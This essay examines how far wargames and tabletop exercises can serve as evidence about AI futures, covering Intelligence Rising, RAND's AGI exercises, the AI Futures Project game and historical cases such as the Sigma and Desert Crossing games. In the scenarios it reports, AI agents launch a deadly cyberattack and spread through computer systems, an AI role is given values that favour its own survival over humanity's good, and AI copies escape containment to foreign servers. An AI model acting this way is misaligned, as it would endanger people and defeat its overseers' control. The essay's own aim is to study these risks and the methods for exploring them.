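# Wargames and tabletop exercises as evidence about AI futures

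## What is a wargame, and what would make one valid?

A wargame is a game in which people take the roles of opposing or interacting parties, make decisions, and face consequences that depend on everyone's decisions. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, listed four features of a wargame in an interview for the Hoover Institution: human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. A tabletop exercise is shorter and consists mostly of discussion, with players responding to a situation that an organiser describes. People commonly use "game" for both.

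*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces military wargames to Prussia in the late eighteenth century, when two teams would fight over a board that represented territory. By the 1960s analysts were simulating nuclear catastrophes, and companies have since used wargames to prepare for rivals, broken supply chains and cyberattacks, according to *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). The method was applied to AI in 2017, when Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI at an Oxford institute. The role-play "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page about the game that Avin and others went on to build.

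Nobody has records of an international crisis over AI more capable than people. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, argue that wargames let researchers study rare events and topics on which evidence is hard to observe. Avin and colleagues borrow a stricter test from the policy scholar Edward Parson, under which role-play suits a problem when the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties, when nobody can list the options in advance, and when many complex organisations may have to work together. AI policy easily meets these conditions. It is harder to establish whether players' decisions are evidence about the decisions of real governments and firms, and the answer depends on what happens during the game.

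### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising takes about four hours, usually with eight to twelve players. They form four teams, which play the governments of the United States and China and the companies Alphabet (which owns Google) and Tencent. The designers have revised the rules several times since the first structured version in 2019. Most of the numbers below come from *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides they show to newcomers.

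A facilitator runs the game. The organisers supply the scenario, meaning the starting situation, the background facts and any scheduled events. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, and a stock of AI researchers, called "AI talent". All teams share a global stability score.

Each turn lasts about half an hour and represents two years. The American players withdraw to their "headquarters" and choose two policy actions, at least one of which must be public. They can choose anything they can put into words. On the first turn, for example, they might announce a licence requirement for the largest AI models and secretly send their hackers into Tencent's network. The designers deliberately made the limit of two actions tight, so that a government that spends its turn on licences and espionage has no attention left for unemployment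 or Taiwan.

Alphabet's players know nothing about the licences yet. They have to choose their own two actions and assign all their researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart on which each discovery makes later ones possible. They try to develop a general language model. If they succeed, they gain a point of talent and can pursue two applications: a text-completion product worth one point of budget and automated propaganda worth one point of soft power.

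All four teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves together. This step, called adjudication, means deciding what happens as a result of the moves, by rule, dice or judgement. For research, Avin and colleagues describe rolling one die for each unit of talent on a project, and the slides count a five or a six as a success. Under these two rules, a single researcher succeeds one time in three, while three researchers on the same project have about a 70% chance of at least one success (1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27). Policy actions also involve dice, but somebody must first decide what an action would amount to, such as whether Washington can nationalise Alphabet in a single turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their facilitators differed on how to resolve nationalisation, and also on how safe an advanced AI system turns out to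 be.

The facilitator narrates the result and adjusts the scores before the next turn. A game usually ends after four to six turns. A team wins if it holds a three-point lead in one of its powers for a full turn, or if it safely builds a "transformative" technology. The slides list two such technologies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and comprehensive AI services are a large collection of narrower systems that can do as much together. Everybody loses if global stability falls to zero, or if a team builds either technology without enough safety work.

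The game ends with a debrief. In Avin and colleagues' version, the facilitator reveals whatever the teams kept hidden, and the players judge how well they served their roles' goals. They also record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. Recording disagreements is easy to skip when everyone is tired, but it is the only point at which players can say that a bad call shaped the outcome.

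### RAND's committee and the AI Futures Project's AI

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that advises government, has by its own count run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, which it presents in *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, or complete playings, of one of them. Ten to 16 players spend two hours as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, they learn that a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own launched the attack and are spreading through the world's computer systems, and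 they advise the president again.

No one in this exercise plays China or the agents. The players argue with their own colleagues, and RAND scripted the second turn beforehand, so it is the same whatever they recommend in the first. By Schneider's list, the exercise has too few consequences. It is a tabletop exercise and hardly a wargame, but that is fine if the aim is to find out what officials would want to know and have ready.

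The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, includes the role that RAND leaves unfilled. It developed its exercise alongside *AI 2027*, its detailed story of how AI might overtake people by the end of that year. The exercise starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. According to the project's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours with eight to 14 players, and most of the more than 30 runs ended with the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

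Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one run, which he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Other players took the roles of the president and his chief of staff, and one man represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI grew more capable at the pace set out in *AI 2027*. A dice roll determined the AI's values, and Adler got an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it had to pick.

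### Teaching, rehearsal and research

One way to sort games is by size. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put decision games at the small end. These last an hour or two, and players answer questions about a situation, but their answers don't change it. Tabletop exercises come next, and then full wargames, which can run for a week, take up to a year to plan and need a separate group of adjudicators. But for anyone who wants to learn from the results, a game's purpose matters more than its size.

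A teaching game succeeds if the players leave understanding something new, and it may exaggerate or simplify as a good lecturer does. An article in the military publication Small Wars Journal describes most wargaming in military training as a group process with no claim to validity in real situations. That can be acceptable for training. A game used for rehearsal is more like a fire drill. RAND says its AGI games prepare policymakers and industry leaders for disruption and let them test strategies, and such practice can be useful even if the real emergency looks different.

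Research games have to produce findings that are true of something outside the room. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a scheme by the wargaming scholar Elizabeth Bartels, who divides games that inform policy by what they are after:

- System exploration games collect experts' mental models of a problem and of how it may develop.
- Alternative conditions games change the circumstances and compare the decisions.
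- Innovation games look for options that nobody has thought of.
- Evaluation games judge what players did against a standard.

RAND's AGI exercises collect the questions officials ask and the capabilities and plans they wish they had, so they are mainly system exploration. A finding from a game like this ("officials did not know which systems they could shut down") is sound if the officials really did not know, even if no rogue AI ever appears.

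Intelligence Rising is an awkward case because CSER uses it both to make radical AI and its risks feel more plausible to officials and students, and to study how those same people think about AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes", but add that it is still useful for exploring plausible futures because players can try almost anything. Three facilitators drew on 43 games run between 2020 and 2024 to produce insights for policymakers, including that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial. These insights may well be right, but a game that teaches the dangers of an AI race has to produce one every time, while a study of whether states will race has to leave a fair chance that they won't. If players leave more worried than they arrived, that shows the teaching worked, but it is poor evidence that their worry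 is correct.

### Four kinds of validity

So validity applies to a particular claim drawn from a game, rather than to the game itself. Social scientists have several separate ways of assessing whether such a claim is valid.

A wargame has internal validity if the factor credited with a difference in outcomes really produced it. Smith and colleagues report that their players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed for the cyberattack. If China had done it, the players saw an act of war that called for moves to pre-empt China around Taiwan; if a rogue AI had, they wanted quick cooperation with Beijing. That finding comes from the players' reasoning aloud, and it is believable. Comparing their advice in the first and second turns would not prove it, though, because by the second turn the players had identified the attacker and the threat had also grown, with the agents seizing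 factories. Comparing the four runs would not prove it either, since the players differed and RAND made small changes to the scenario along the way. A clean test would assign players to groups at random and give every group the same briefing apart from the line that names the attacker. RAND has sketched something a little like this for future runs, in which players might be able to trace the attack quickly.

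Suppose somebody ran the clean test and found that groups that blame the AI telephone Beijing, while groups that blame China mobilise. External validity is how far that result would hold in a real crisis, where decision-makers would have allies calling them and their own careers at risk. In all four of RAND's runs, the invited players, a mixture of officials and analysts, wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI. A future cabinet might still decide that being caught talking to Beijing was too risky. Some wargamers don't expect a game's results to hold in a real crisis, because they use games to explore possibilities rather than make predictions.

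Construct validity concerns whether something in the game, such as a role, rule or score, accurately represents what it stands for. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of tests on AI systems, considers, among other things, whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. The same question applies to games. Intelligence Rising uses talent to represent a team's capacity for AI research. This was a fair choice in 2019, when DeepMind's concentration of researchers seemed to explain its lead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves write that computing power has since become a dominant factor in who holds power at the frontier, but in the player slides, teams still do their research with talent alone. If one company's poaching of another's staff decided a run, that might be a lesson about AI companies or a game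 artifact, meaning an outcome that comes from the game's rules, format or ending and not from anything the game represents.

Ecological validity is how closely the setting and the decisions resemble those of real life, and Lin-Greenberg and colleagues identify it as a strength of wargames. RAND's exercise has a good deal of it, because a dozen people sit around a table, a specialist briefs them on patchy intelligence, staff have drafted the options, and the group has to send the president a recommendation. Intelligence Rising has much less, because players decide two years of a company's strategy in half an hour by allocating points.

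A game can have one of these without the others. RAND's exercise looks and feels like a committee in a crisis, but with four runs and a shifting scenario it can establish little about causes. An online survey could show two thousand people one of two paragraphs, chosen at random, and ask whether to bomb a data centre. A difference between the groups' answers could then be attributed to the paragraph, but taking the survey would feel nothing like being president. In the AI Futures exercise, the player acting as president has to deal with an AI whose motives he cannot see, which is quite possibly what a real president would face. But Adler admits that the AI is only as clever as the person playing it, which makes it a poor stand-in for superintelligence.

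Improving one kind of validity can also reduce another. To compare twenty runs of Intelligence Rising properly, researchers would have to stop the facilitators from improvising and restrict what the players may do. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they use the game to explore the future because players are free to try almost anything.

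## Does a game forecast the future or only suggest possibilities?

The AI Futures Project sums up its exercise on its website: there are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and in a few cases there is a third world war. A reader could take any of three claims from this:

- **Possibility:** a race to build superhuman AI could lead to an invasion of Taiwan, and the players found a route by which it might.
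- **Claim about play:** people who play this game invade Taiwan fairly often.
- **Forecast:** if such a race begins, China will probably invade Taiwan.

A single run of a game can show that something is possible, so long as every step could also happen outside the game. A claim about how people play the game needs many runs and an honest count of the results, and can be true even if nothing of the kind ever happens in the world. A forecast needs a reason to think that real governments will do what the players did. These claims are easy to confuse because the same words can express all three. For example, "AI races are destabilising", one of the insights from Intelligence Rising, could be any of them.

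Even a possibility suggested by a game needs to be checked outside it. If players reach a disaster because the facilitator let the US government nationalise Alphabet in one turn, a lawyer still has to check whether the government could legally do that so quickly.

### The argument for stopping at possibilities

Many professional wargamers think a game can only establish that something is possible. They argue that because players' decisions drive a wargame, each run records only what particular people did, and others might have acted differently. Peter Perla, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses for more than thirty years, included the role of players' decisions in his definition of a wargame. In the 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists both took part in political-military games about the Cold War. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians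 were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists held back. Anybody who had seen only one group play would have drawn the wrong lesson about what usually happens.

People turn to games for problems they understand badly. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, written when he chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, borrows a scale of ignorance from John Hanley's dissertation on wargaming. The scale starts with engineering problems that have known solutions. It then moves to problems where analysts know the odds, such as the chance that a submarine is in a given stretch of ocean, and to problems where the outcome depends on what an opponent chooses. It ends with what Hanley calls structural indeterminacy, where people know too little to describe the problem in any of those ways. Rubel puts war in this last category. Nobody can write the correct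 rules for something that nobody fully understands, so any result depends on the rules chosen and the judgement of whoever applies them. Rubel calls the resulting knowledge "indicative", meaning that at best it points to possibilities and to some likely causes and effects. AI that outperforms people at everything surely belongs in the same category, and designers of games about it have no past cases to study, as naval officers do.

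Most games also take place only once, which makes it hard to tell a typical result from a fluke. Rubel describes a board game at the Naval War College in which a weak Red fleet destroyed a stronger Blue one. Red needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit, and rolled five hits in a row. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about three in ten thousand. One Blue player complained that they were playing "a dice game, not a capabilities game". Over a thousand runs, everyone would have recognised the result as a freak, but the students had only one run.

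A finding that recurs across many games is not necessarily a reliable forecast. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it came up. He objects that the system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts, and that the same people tend to be invited to one game after another, so one person's favourite idea could become a recurring finding. Games also have different purposes. He imagines two in which several ships of the same new class sink. In one, the umpires are testing the ship's defences, and in the other they sink the ships on purpose to see how the staff handle the reports. Adding up the losses would not show how vulnerable the ship is. Rubel concludes from these problems that a wargame "can never be truly predictive".

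Robert Levine, an analyst at RAND, was harsher. In the early 1960s RAND was running crisis games, and Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, hoped to use them to find common patterns of action and infer what the military would need in a real crisis. The report's acknowledgements list Levine among the players. In 1964 he argued about the method with his colleagues Thomas Schelling and William Jones in drafts circulated within RAND, and he later republished the exchange as Levine, Schelling and Jones (1991), *Crisis games 27 years later*.

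Levine doubted that games were even a good source of hypotheses. The gaming blog A Horse of Peas (2007) summarises his reasons. Scenarios far removed from current events give the players "ersatz history", and the players are "ersatz people" who don't share the characteristics of the leaders they represent. Both bias the ideas that come out. A scenario can also come to feel probable merely because the players have spent time in it, while the alternatives stay abstract. Levine warned that if a report words a game result so that it could pass for a policy conclusion, somebody will probably read it as one.

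Schelling replied that games do something analysts cannot do alone. He defined a game as having at least two separate groups that make decisions without seeing each other's plans or information. This produces bluffs, threats and misunderstandings, which cannot arise within a single team working together. A game also shows its designer how obvious something is to other people. Schelling compared the designer to an artist who hides a face in a picture and, because he put it there, has to show the picture to somebody else to learn how hard the face is to find. In 1987 he added that nobody, however rigorous, is able "to draw up a list of things that would never occur to him", a remark that Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes from his essay on war games.

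Schelling's defence of games doesn't require them to forecast anything. He and Levine disagree about whether the ideas from a game are worth having, and Schelling seems right, because the harm from missing a good idea can far outweigh the afternoon spent checking a bad one. But his defence only covers games that meet his definition, and RAND's exercise about rogue AI does not. It puts every player on the same American committee, so it can reveal what officials overlook and how they argue, but it cannot produce a misunderstanding between Washington and Beijing.

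Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by proposing that designers start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. His examples were the Arab–Israeli conflict and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, both of which outlasted the decade. He admitted that such games were imperfect but said he knew of no method he trusted more. His approach is harder to apply to AI because, although a designer can take the rivalry between the United States and China from the newspapers, nobody knows what the equipment will be.

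### What a game can show beyond a possibility

Rubel's argument rules out certainty in wargame predictions, but a forecast doesn't have to be certain. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is predicting the weather even though it may stay dry. Rubel says a wargame cannot predict because war is full of accidents, so even the right decision may fail. Yet he grants that valid knowledge is predictive insofar as it helps people choose better than chance. His premises show that nobody can get a probability directly from a game, but they leave open whether a game should change a probability estimate, and by how much.

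He also describes findings that did not depend on the scenario being realistic. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help in a disaster rather than wait for it to arrive. This was a fact about federal rules, so it would have been true even if the game's disaster had been absurd. Similarly, players who pass orders through a real chain of command are really communicating, even in a fictional battle.

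Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that researchers can use games both to develop theories and to test them, either by running new games or by studying the records of old ones. A game can test a theory without predicting what will happen. For example, one theory might be that governments race to build dangerous AI only because they don't understand the danger. A designer could brief two teams thoroughly on the danger and let them play. If they race anyway, and explain that each feared the other would, then people who understood the danger will have raced, at least in a game. A defender of the theory could reply that real leaders would behave differently, but would then have to explain why.

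In this example the players' reasons matter as much as their moves. The Hoover Institution likewise holds that wargames are mainly useful for understanding the choices that lead to an outcome, and cannot predict what will happen in a crisis. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?* (2024), a concept paper on the epistemology of wargaming that has not been peer reviewed, adds that players can reach the same decision by quite different reasoning. One team might telephone Beijing for help and another to buy time, but an analyst who recorded only the calls would count both as cooperation.

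Hoover's call for researchers to look for patterns across games only partly conflicts with Rubel's objection to counting. Rubel exempts games designed for comparison with each other, and he accepts that simple games, played many times, can yield valid statistics about command and control. Jacquelyn Schneider told the Hoover Institution that when she published a series of games she had run over three years, she had to release details of the design and data so that others could replicate her work. Counts from a series like that can support claims about how people play. Counts from the AI games are weaker evidence, because the rules of Intelligence Rising and RAND's scenario both changed along the way.

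A Lawfare article on wargaming methods compares games with survey experiments and formal models, which analysts also use to generate synthetic data when real-world data is scarce. Economists learn from models they know to be false, but they have to be careful about which conclusions they apply to the real economy. Wargamers have to be careful in the same way about what they conclude from games.

The conclusions that carry over from a game depend on its organisers' purpose. Elizabeth Bartels's four types of policy game, introduced in the previous section, each support a different inference. The examples below are invented.

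| Type of game | A conclusion it can support | A conclusion that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | These officials did not know who could order a data centre to shut down. | Governments will be too slow to shut down a rogue AI. |
| Alternative conditions | Groups that blamed China for an attack mobilised more often than groups that blamed an AI. | Washington will mobilise if it blames China. |
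| Innovation | One team thought of trading chips for inspections, an option the organisers had missed. | Beijing would accept the trade. |
| Evaluation | The containment plan failed once copies of the AI reached servers abroad. | A plan that survived the game is safe. |

An innovation game can succeed in a single run, since an idea needs to come up only once. An alternative conditions game needs enough comparable groups to rule out chance or a forceful player as the explanation for differences between them. In an evaluation game, one plausible failure is a good reason to fix a plan, but one success may only mean that the opposing players did badly. In a system exploration game, most of the data is what people say. Bartels's scheme includes such games, but Rubel thinks that an event which yields only the participants' remarks isn't a wargame at all, and he cites the insiders' name for it,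 BOGSAT, a "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". His complaint is fair if the organisers claim to have learned how a war would go, but less so if they wanted to learn what the participants believed.

Bartels's *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016) offers sponsors the rule of thumb that broad, open questions tend to produce areas for further analysis, while focused questions tend to produce more specific hypotheses. Both give the sponsor something to investigate. Another War on the Rocks article, by a designer of national security games, warns against expecting a game to predict credibly how a new weapon will perform, and recommends combining games with modelling and exercises. This limit is severe for AI because so much depends on how well the systems perform. If an AI in a game breaks into a power grid, it does so because the scenario or the adjudicator allowed it, so the players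 learn nothing about whether a real AI could.

### How far should a game move a belief?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a way to answer this. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a real American cabinet, faced with an AI out of control, would seek China's help. She then watches a game in which the players do seek it. How much she should change her estimate depends on how often players would do this if a real cabinet would, and how often they would do it if a real cabinet would not.

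Suppose players have an 80% chance of seeking help if the hypothesis is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Out of 100 possible worlds, the hypothesis is true in 20, and the players seek help in 16 of those. It is false in the other 80, and the players seek help in 48 of those. The players therefore seek help in 64 worlds, and the hypothesis is true in 16 of them. If the analyst sees the players seek help, her probability should rise from 20% to 25%.

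Now suppose that players would seek help only 10% of the time if the hypothesis were false. That happens in 8 of the 80 worlds, so 24 worlds match what she saw, and the hypothesis is true in 16 of them. Her probability should rise to 67%. The game was the same in both cases, and so was the players' decision. Written as a formula, with H for the hypothesis and E for what happened in the game:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

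If players would behave the same way whether or not the hypothesis were true, the game's results should not change the probability of the hypothesis, even if every run came out the same way.

The second figure, P(E | not H), matters most when it is small. In the 67% example, raising the first figure from 80% to 90% increases the answer to only 69%, while raising the second from 10% to 20% cuts it to 50%.

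Nobody knows how often players in an AI game cooperate when real governments wouldn't. To measure this, researchers would need real AI crises in which governments did not cooperate, and games about those crises played by people who didn't know the outcome. They could then count how often the players cooperated. Kesten Green has compared role-players' decisions with what the real parties did in ordinary conflicts, but for a crisis over superhuman AI there are no real decisions to compare. An experimental wargame, which is run many times with one feature varied, can measure how a change in the scenario alters players' choices, but not how often players choose things that governments wouldn't.

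Without a measurement, an analyst can still estimate how likely players are to cooperate when a real cabinet would not. The players who wanted a back channel to Beijing in RAND's four runs had no voters to face, and no opposing team could exploit the offer. Both conditions make cooperation easier in the game than in a crisis, so the chance is probably closer to 60% than to 10%.

Four runs are better evidence than one, but perhaps not by much. With figures of 80% and 60%, each run that shows cooperation multiplies the odds by 4/3. If the runs were independent, four of them would multiply the odds by (4/3)⁴, or about 3.2, and take the analyst from 20% to 44%. But Rubel's objection to counting applies here, because RAND's runs shared most of a scenario, a format and a list of the kinds of people to invite. If the players cooperated because of something in the scenario, they would do so every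 time, and four runs would give her about as much evidence as one, which would take her only to 25%.

### Why a played future feels likely

People update on games informally, and there is reason to expect that they update too much. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described asking specialists to think through possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, in increasing detail. As they did so, they raised their probabilities for one future after another, until the probabilities of futures that could not all happen added up to more than 100%. The experts he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and were generally the better forecasters, did this more than the hedgehogs, who stuck to one big idea. The foxes' open-mindedness made it easier for them to find each new story convincing.

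An invented example shows how the error arises. A specialist gives the break-up of a country a 10% chance. Asked to consider separately a break-up after a referendum, after a court ruling and after a financial crisis, she finds each story believable and gives each 6%. Her total is now 18%, although she has learned nothing new about the country and has only thought of more ways it could break up. If she had overlooked some of them before, she may be right to raise her estimate, but then she has to lower the chance that the country stays together by the same amount. Tetlock's experts did not make this adjustment.

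Games produce this effect especially strongly. Perla and McGrady (2011) argue that wargames owe their power to storytelling. According to a column on teaching with simulations in World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*, they argue that gains and losses in a good game carry psychological weight, which gives players a stake and makes their decisions more realistic. This is an advantage over a questionnaire, but it also means that players leave with a vivid memory of one future and no memory of the others, as Levine feared. Adler came away from the AI Futures exercise thinking differently about AI risk. He may well have learned something true, but the change in his thinking doesn't show that he did, because a gripping session about an unlikely future would have changed it too.

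As a precaution, players could write down probabilities for every outcome, not just the one they played, before the game and again a week later, with each list adding up to 100%. Organisers could then see whether the game had added information or only made the played outcome more vivid.

### How wargames informed AI 2027

The question matters most for *AI 2027*, because its authors do make a forecast. They call the story their best guess about what superhuman AI might bring, informed by trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. According to the AI Futures Project, the wargames were more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of different people. A review in Inference Magazine suggests that readers can take *AI 2027* as a scenario forecast or as speculative fiction, and recommends both. The authors act like forecasters, offering to bet against people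 who disagree with them about a forecast and to pay at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds on an important one.

"Informed" could mean that a game suggested an idea, made it seem likely, or changed a number. Which of these happened probably varies across the story. AI 2027 says its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 rely heavily on extending straight lines on graphs of computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores, and games have no bearing on those trends. After that, it expects AI to speed up AI research, and its forecasts become much less certain. Its median guess is that AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027, but it considers a pace about five times faster or slower plausible. Playing the game cannot narrow that range. Most runs of the exercise end in superintelligence mainly because of the pace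 that the designers chose for the AI.

Games could help with questions about what governments and companies do under pressure, such as whether a president would take over an AI company or whether China would move on Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Extrapolating trends doesn't answer these questions. The exercise begins in April 2027 because, according to the project, this is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", so the games cover the part of the forecast that has the least other support. They are well suited to suggesting possibilities there, and Schelling would have approved of asking hundreds of people, some from AI companies and Congress, to look for moves that four authors might have missed.

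Games are much weaker evidence of what is likely than of what is possible. For example, the games always include cyberattacks, but players who start with a theft and a race would probably hack each other whether or not real governments would. The finding is close to 100% likely in either case, so by Bayes' rule it should hardly change anyone's estimate of what governments would do, though it is easy to believe for other reasons that states hack each other. The occasional world war is more interesting because the starting position doesn't force it. A few cases in more than 30 runs show that some players can end up there, but we can't tell from the runs whether leaders would do so more or less often than players.

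The evidence is also partly circular, because earlier exercises informed *AI 2027* and the exercise now starts from that story. If new players arrive at similar events, that only weakly confirms the story, since they started from it and the same people wrote it and designed the game. A better test would be a game designed by people who think *AI 2027* is wrong, starting from their own account of 2027. The project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and a winning entry could be the starting point.

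## How often have past games anticipated real events?

Nobody has compiled a record of how often past games turned out right, which an analyst would need in order to judge how far a game should change her estimate. People who defend the method usually start with its handful of famous successes.

### Nimitz and the interwar games

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, repeatedly played war games in which the enemy was Japan, code-named Orange. Chester Nimitz studied there in 1922 and 1923 and commanded the Pacific Fleet for nearly all of the real war. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning* quotes the historian Craig Symonds as saying that Nimitz later declared the games had anticipated every event of the war "at some level", except the kamikaze attacks.

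Officers who play a war for twenty years, in many versions, will have seen something like almost anything that could happen in it. That is excellent preparation, because an admiral who has already lost a campaign against Japan in the game room is less likely to freeze when a real one goes badly. But nobody in 1940 could have picked out the game that would come true, so the games were not a forecast. Nimitz also gave the games at his old college too much credit. Japanese torpedoes had a much longer range than American officers believed, and they sank or crippled American cruisers off Guadalcanal in 1942 before the navy understood what was hitting its ships.

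### The Sigma games on Vietnam

From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon ran ten political-military games about Southeast Asia, the Sigma games. The game of 6–9 April 1964 had three teams of about 15 players, according to the catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. According to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), the transcript of a panel on the series, Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist guerrillas in the South), and Yellow played China. The teams sent each other messages describing their moves. A control team of experts judged the effects, updated the scenario and asked for another round. Players in the series included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, the head of the CIA, John McCone, and the Air Force chief of staff, Curtis LeMay.

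*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that in game after game Blue tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, and failed each time. The report on the 1962 game, which began with a crisis in Laos, had already concluded that any American troops sent in "will be there for some time". Players and organisers also expected trouble with public opinion at home.

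Some of the details look strikingly accurate. Jacob Ganz, who manages Hoover's wargaming programme, told the audience that the games had American bombing starting in the early spring of 1965, and the real campaign began on 2 March. The games also had Marines landing at Da Nang on 26 February, and the real landing was on 8 March. The Hoover Institution claims in its summary of the event that the games "accurately predicted the dates". That is an overstatement, since the landing date was ten days off, but it was still remarkably close.

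The match between the Sigma games and later events is less remarkable given who was playing. Bundy and the Joint Chiefs were deciding whether to bomb and whether to send troops, and their staffs were writing the plans. When such people say in a game what the United States will do next spring, they are reporting their own intentions, so a match is weak evidence that games can forecast what anyone else will do. The figure of 500,000 troops "eventually" needed, which the United States reached by the end of 1967, probably did not come from playing out the war. Ganz said that the events in a Sigma game usually covered two to four months, so the figure was probably somebody's projection.

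The finding about bombing deserves more respect, because it went against what Blue kept trying to do. But the control team decided how much the bombs damaged North Vietnam's will to fight, so the finding was largely the control team's opinion. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower, and Blue and control were still arguing about it in 1966. The control team's experts were right, and the game usefully let them confront senior officials with their judgement, but they would have been just as right in a memo. RAND researchers reached a similar view by interviewing nearly 150 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors.

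McCone and George Ball, the undersecretary of state, recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air attacks on the North when a recent game had shown they would not work. But Bundy, LeMay and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the games as useless or biased. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results ever reached President Johnson.

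Johnson might have sent the Marines even if he had fully believed the Sigma reports. The historian Mark Moyar argued at the Hoover event that Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought that losing South Vietnam, and then other countries in Asia, would be much worse.

### Desert Crossing

In June 1999 US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, gathered more than 70 officials for Desert Crossing, a discussion of a draft plan for Iraq after Saddam Hussein. The Hoover Institution's catalogue describes it as a three-day seminar. Participants examined the plan's phases and risks, and nobody seems to have played the Iraqis. It was therefore closer to a tabletop exercise than a wargame, although it is famous as a wargame.

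The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, made the documents public. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother 2006), the Archive's introduction to them, highlights the warnings. Participants feared that rivals would fight for power, that Iraq would break apart along religious and ethnic lines, and that Iraqis would reject a new government they saw as weak or as a tool of foreigners. Some groups expected widespread bloodshed. Much of this happened after the 2003 invasion, and by 2006 Sunni and Shia militias were killing each other's civilians in large numbers.

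Other parts of the exercise are harder to score. The participants agreed that the United States would not intervene without coalition support unless something dire happened, such as Iraq using weapons of mass destruction. In 2003 Iraq had used no such weapons, but the United States invaded, and Britain, Australia and Poland sent troops. Whether the prediction was wrong depends on whether "coalition support" meant a few allies or an alliance like the one that fought Iraq in 1991, and the phrase could mean either.

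General Anthony Zinni, who commanded CENTCOM in 1999, had planned for 400,000 troops, about 240,000 more than Washington later approved. The archive's director, Thomas Blanton, argued in CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems* that the game showed Iraq would have become a failed state even with 400,000 troops. He may be right, but the United States never sent that many, so events in Iraq can't confirm it.

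Zinni said he organised the exercise because he had noticed that the military had a plan to defeat Saddam's army but none to rebuild the country, so he held its central worry before the discussion began. Brookings' *Lesson from a Future War with Iraq* describes another game that raised a similar worry. With American forces outside Baghdad, the American team could not agree on who should replace Saddam and turned away an Iraqi general who offered to remove him. The real Bush administration was also divided over who should govern, though no general is known to have made such an offer. A worry that separate organisers arrive at counts for more than one that a single organiser arrives at twice.

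Hardly anyone acted on Desert Crossing. Zinni asked the State Department and other agencies to plan for reconstruction, and they refused. When war seemed close, he called CENTCOM and told his successors to revisit the exercise. By his account, they had never heard of it.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran its Crimson Contagion exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019, four months before officials learned of COVID-19. In the scenario, tourists catch a new strain of bird flu in China and carry it home, and it spreads through the United States from Chicago. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part. Many players worked in their real operations centres and used their real procedures, which makes this a functional exercise, a more demanding format than a tabletop discussion.

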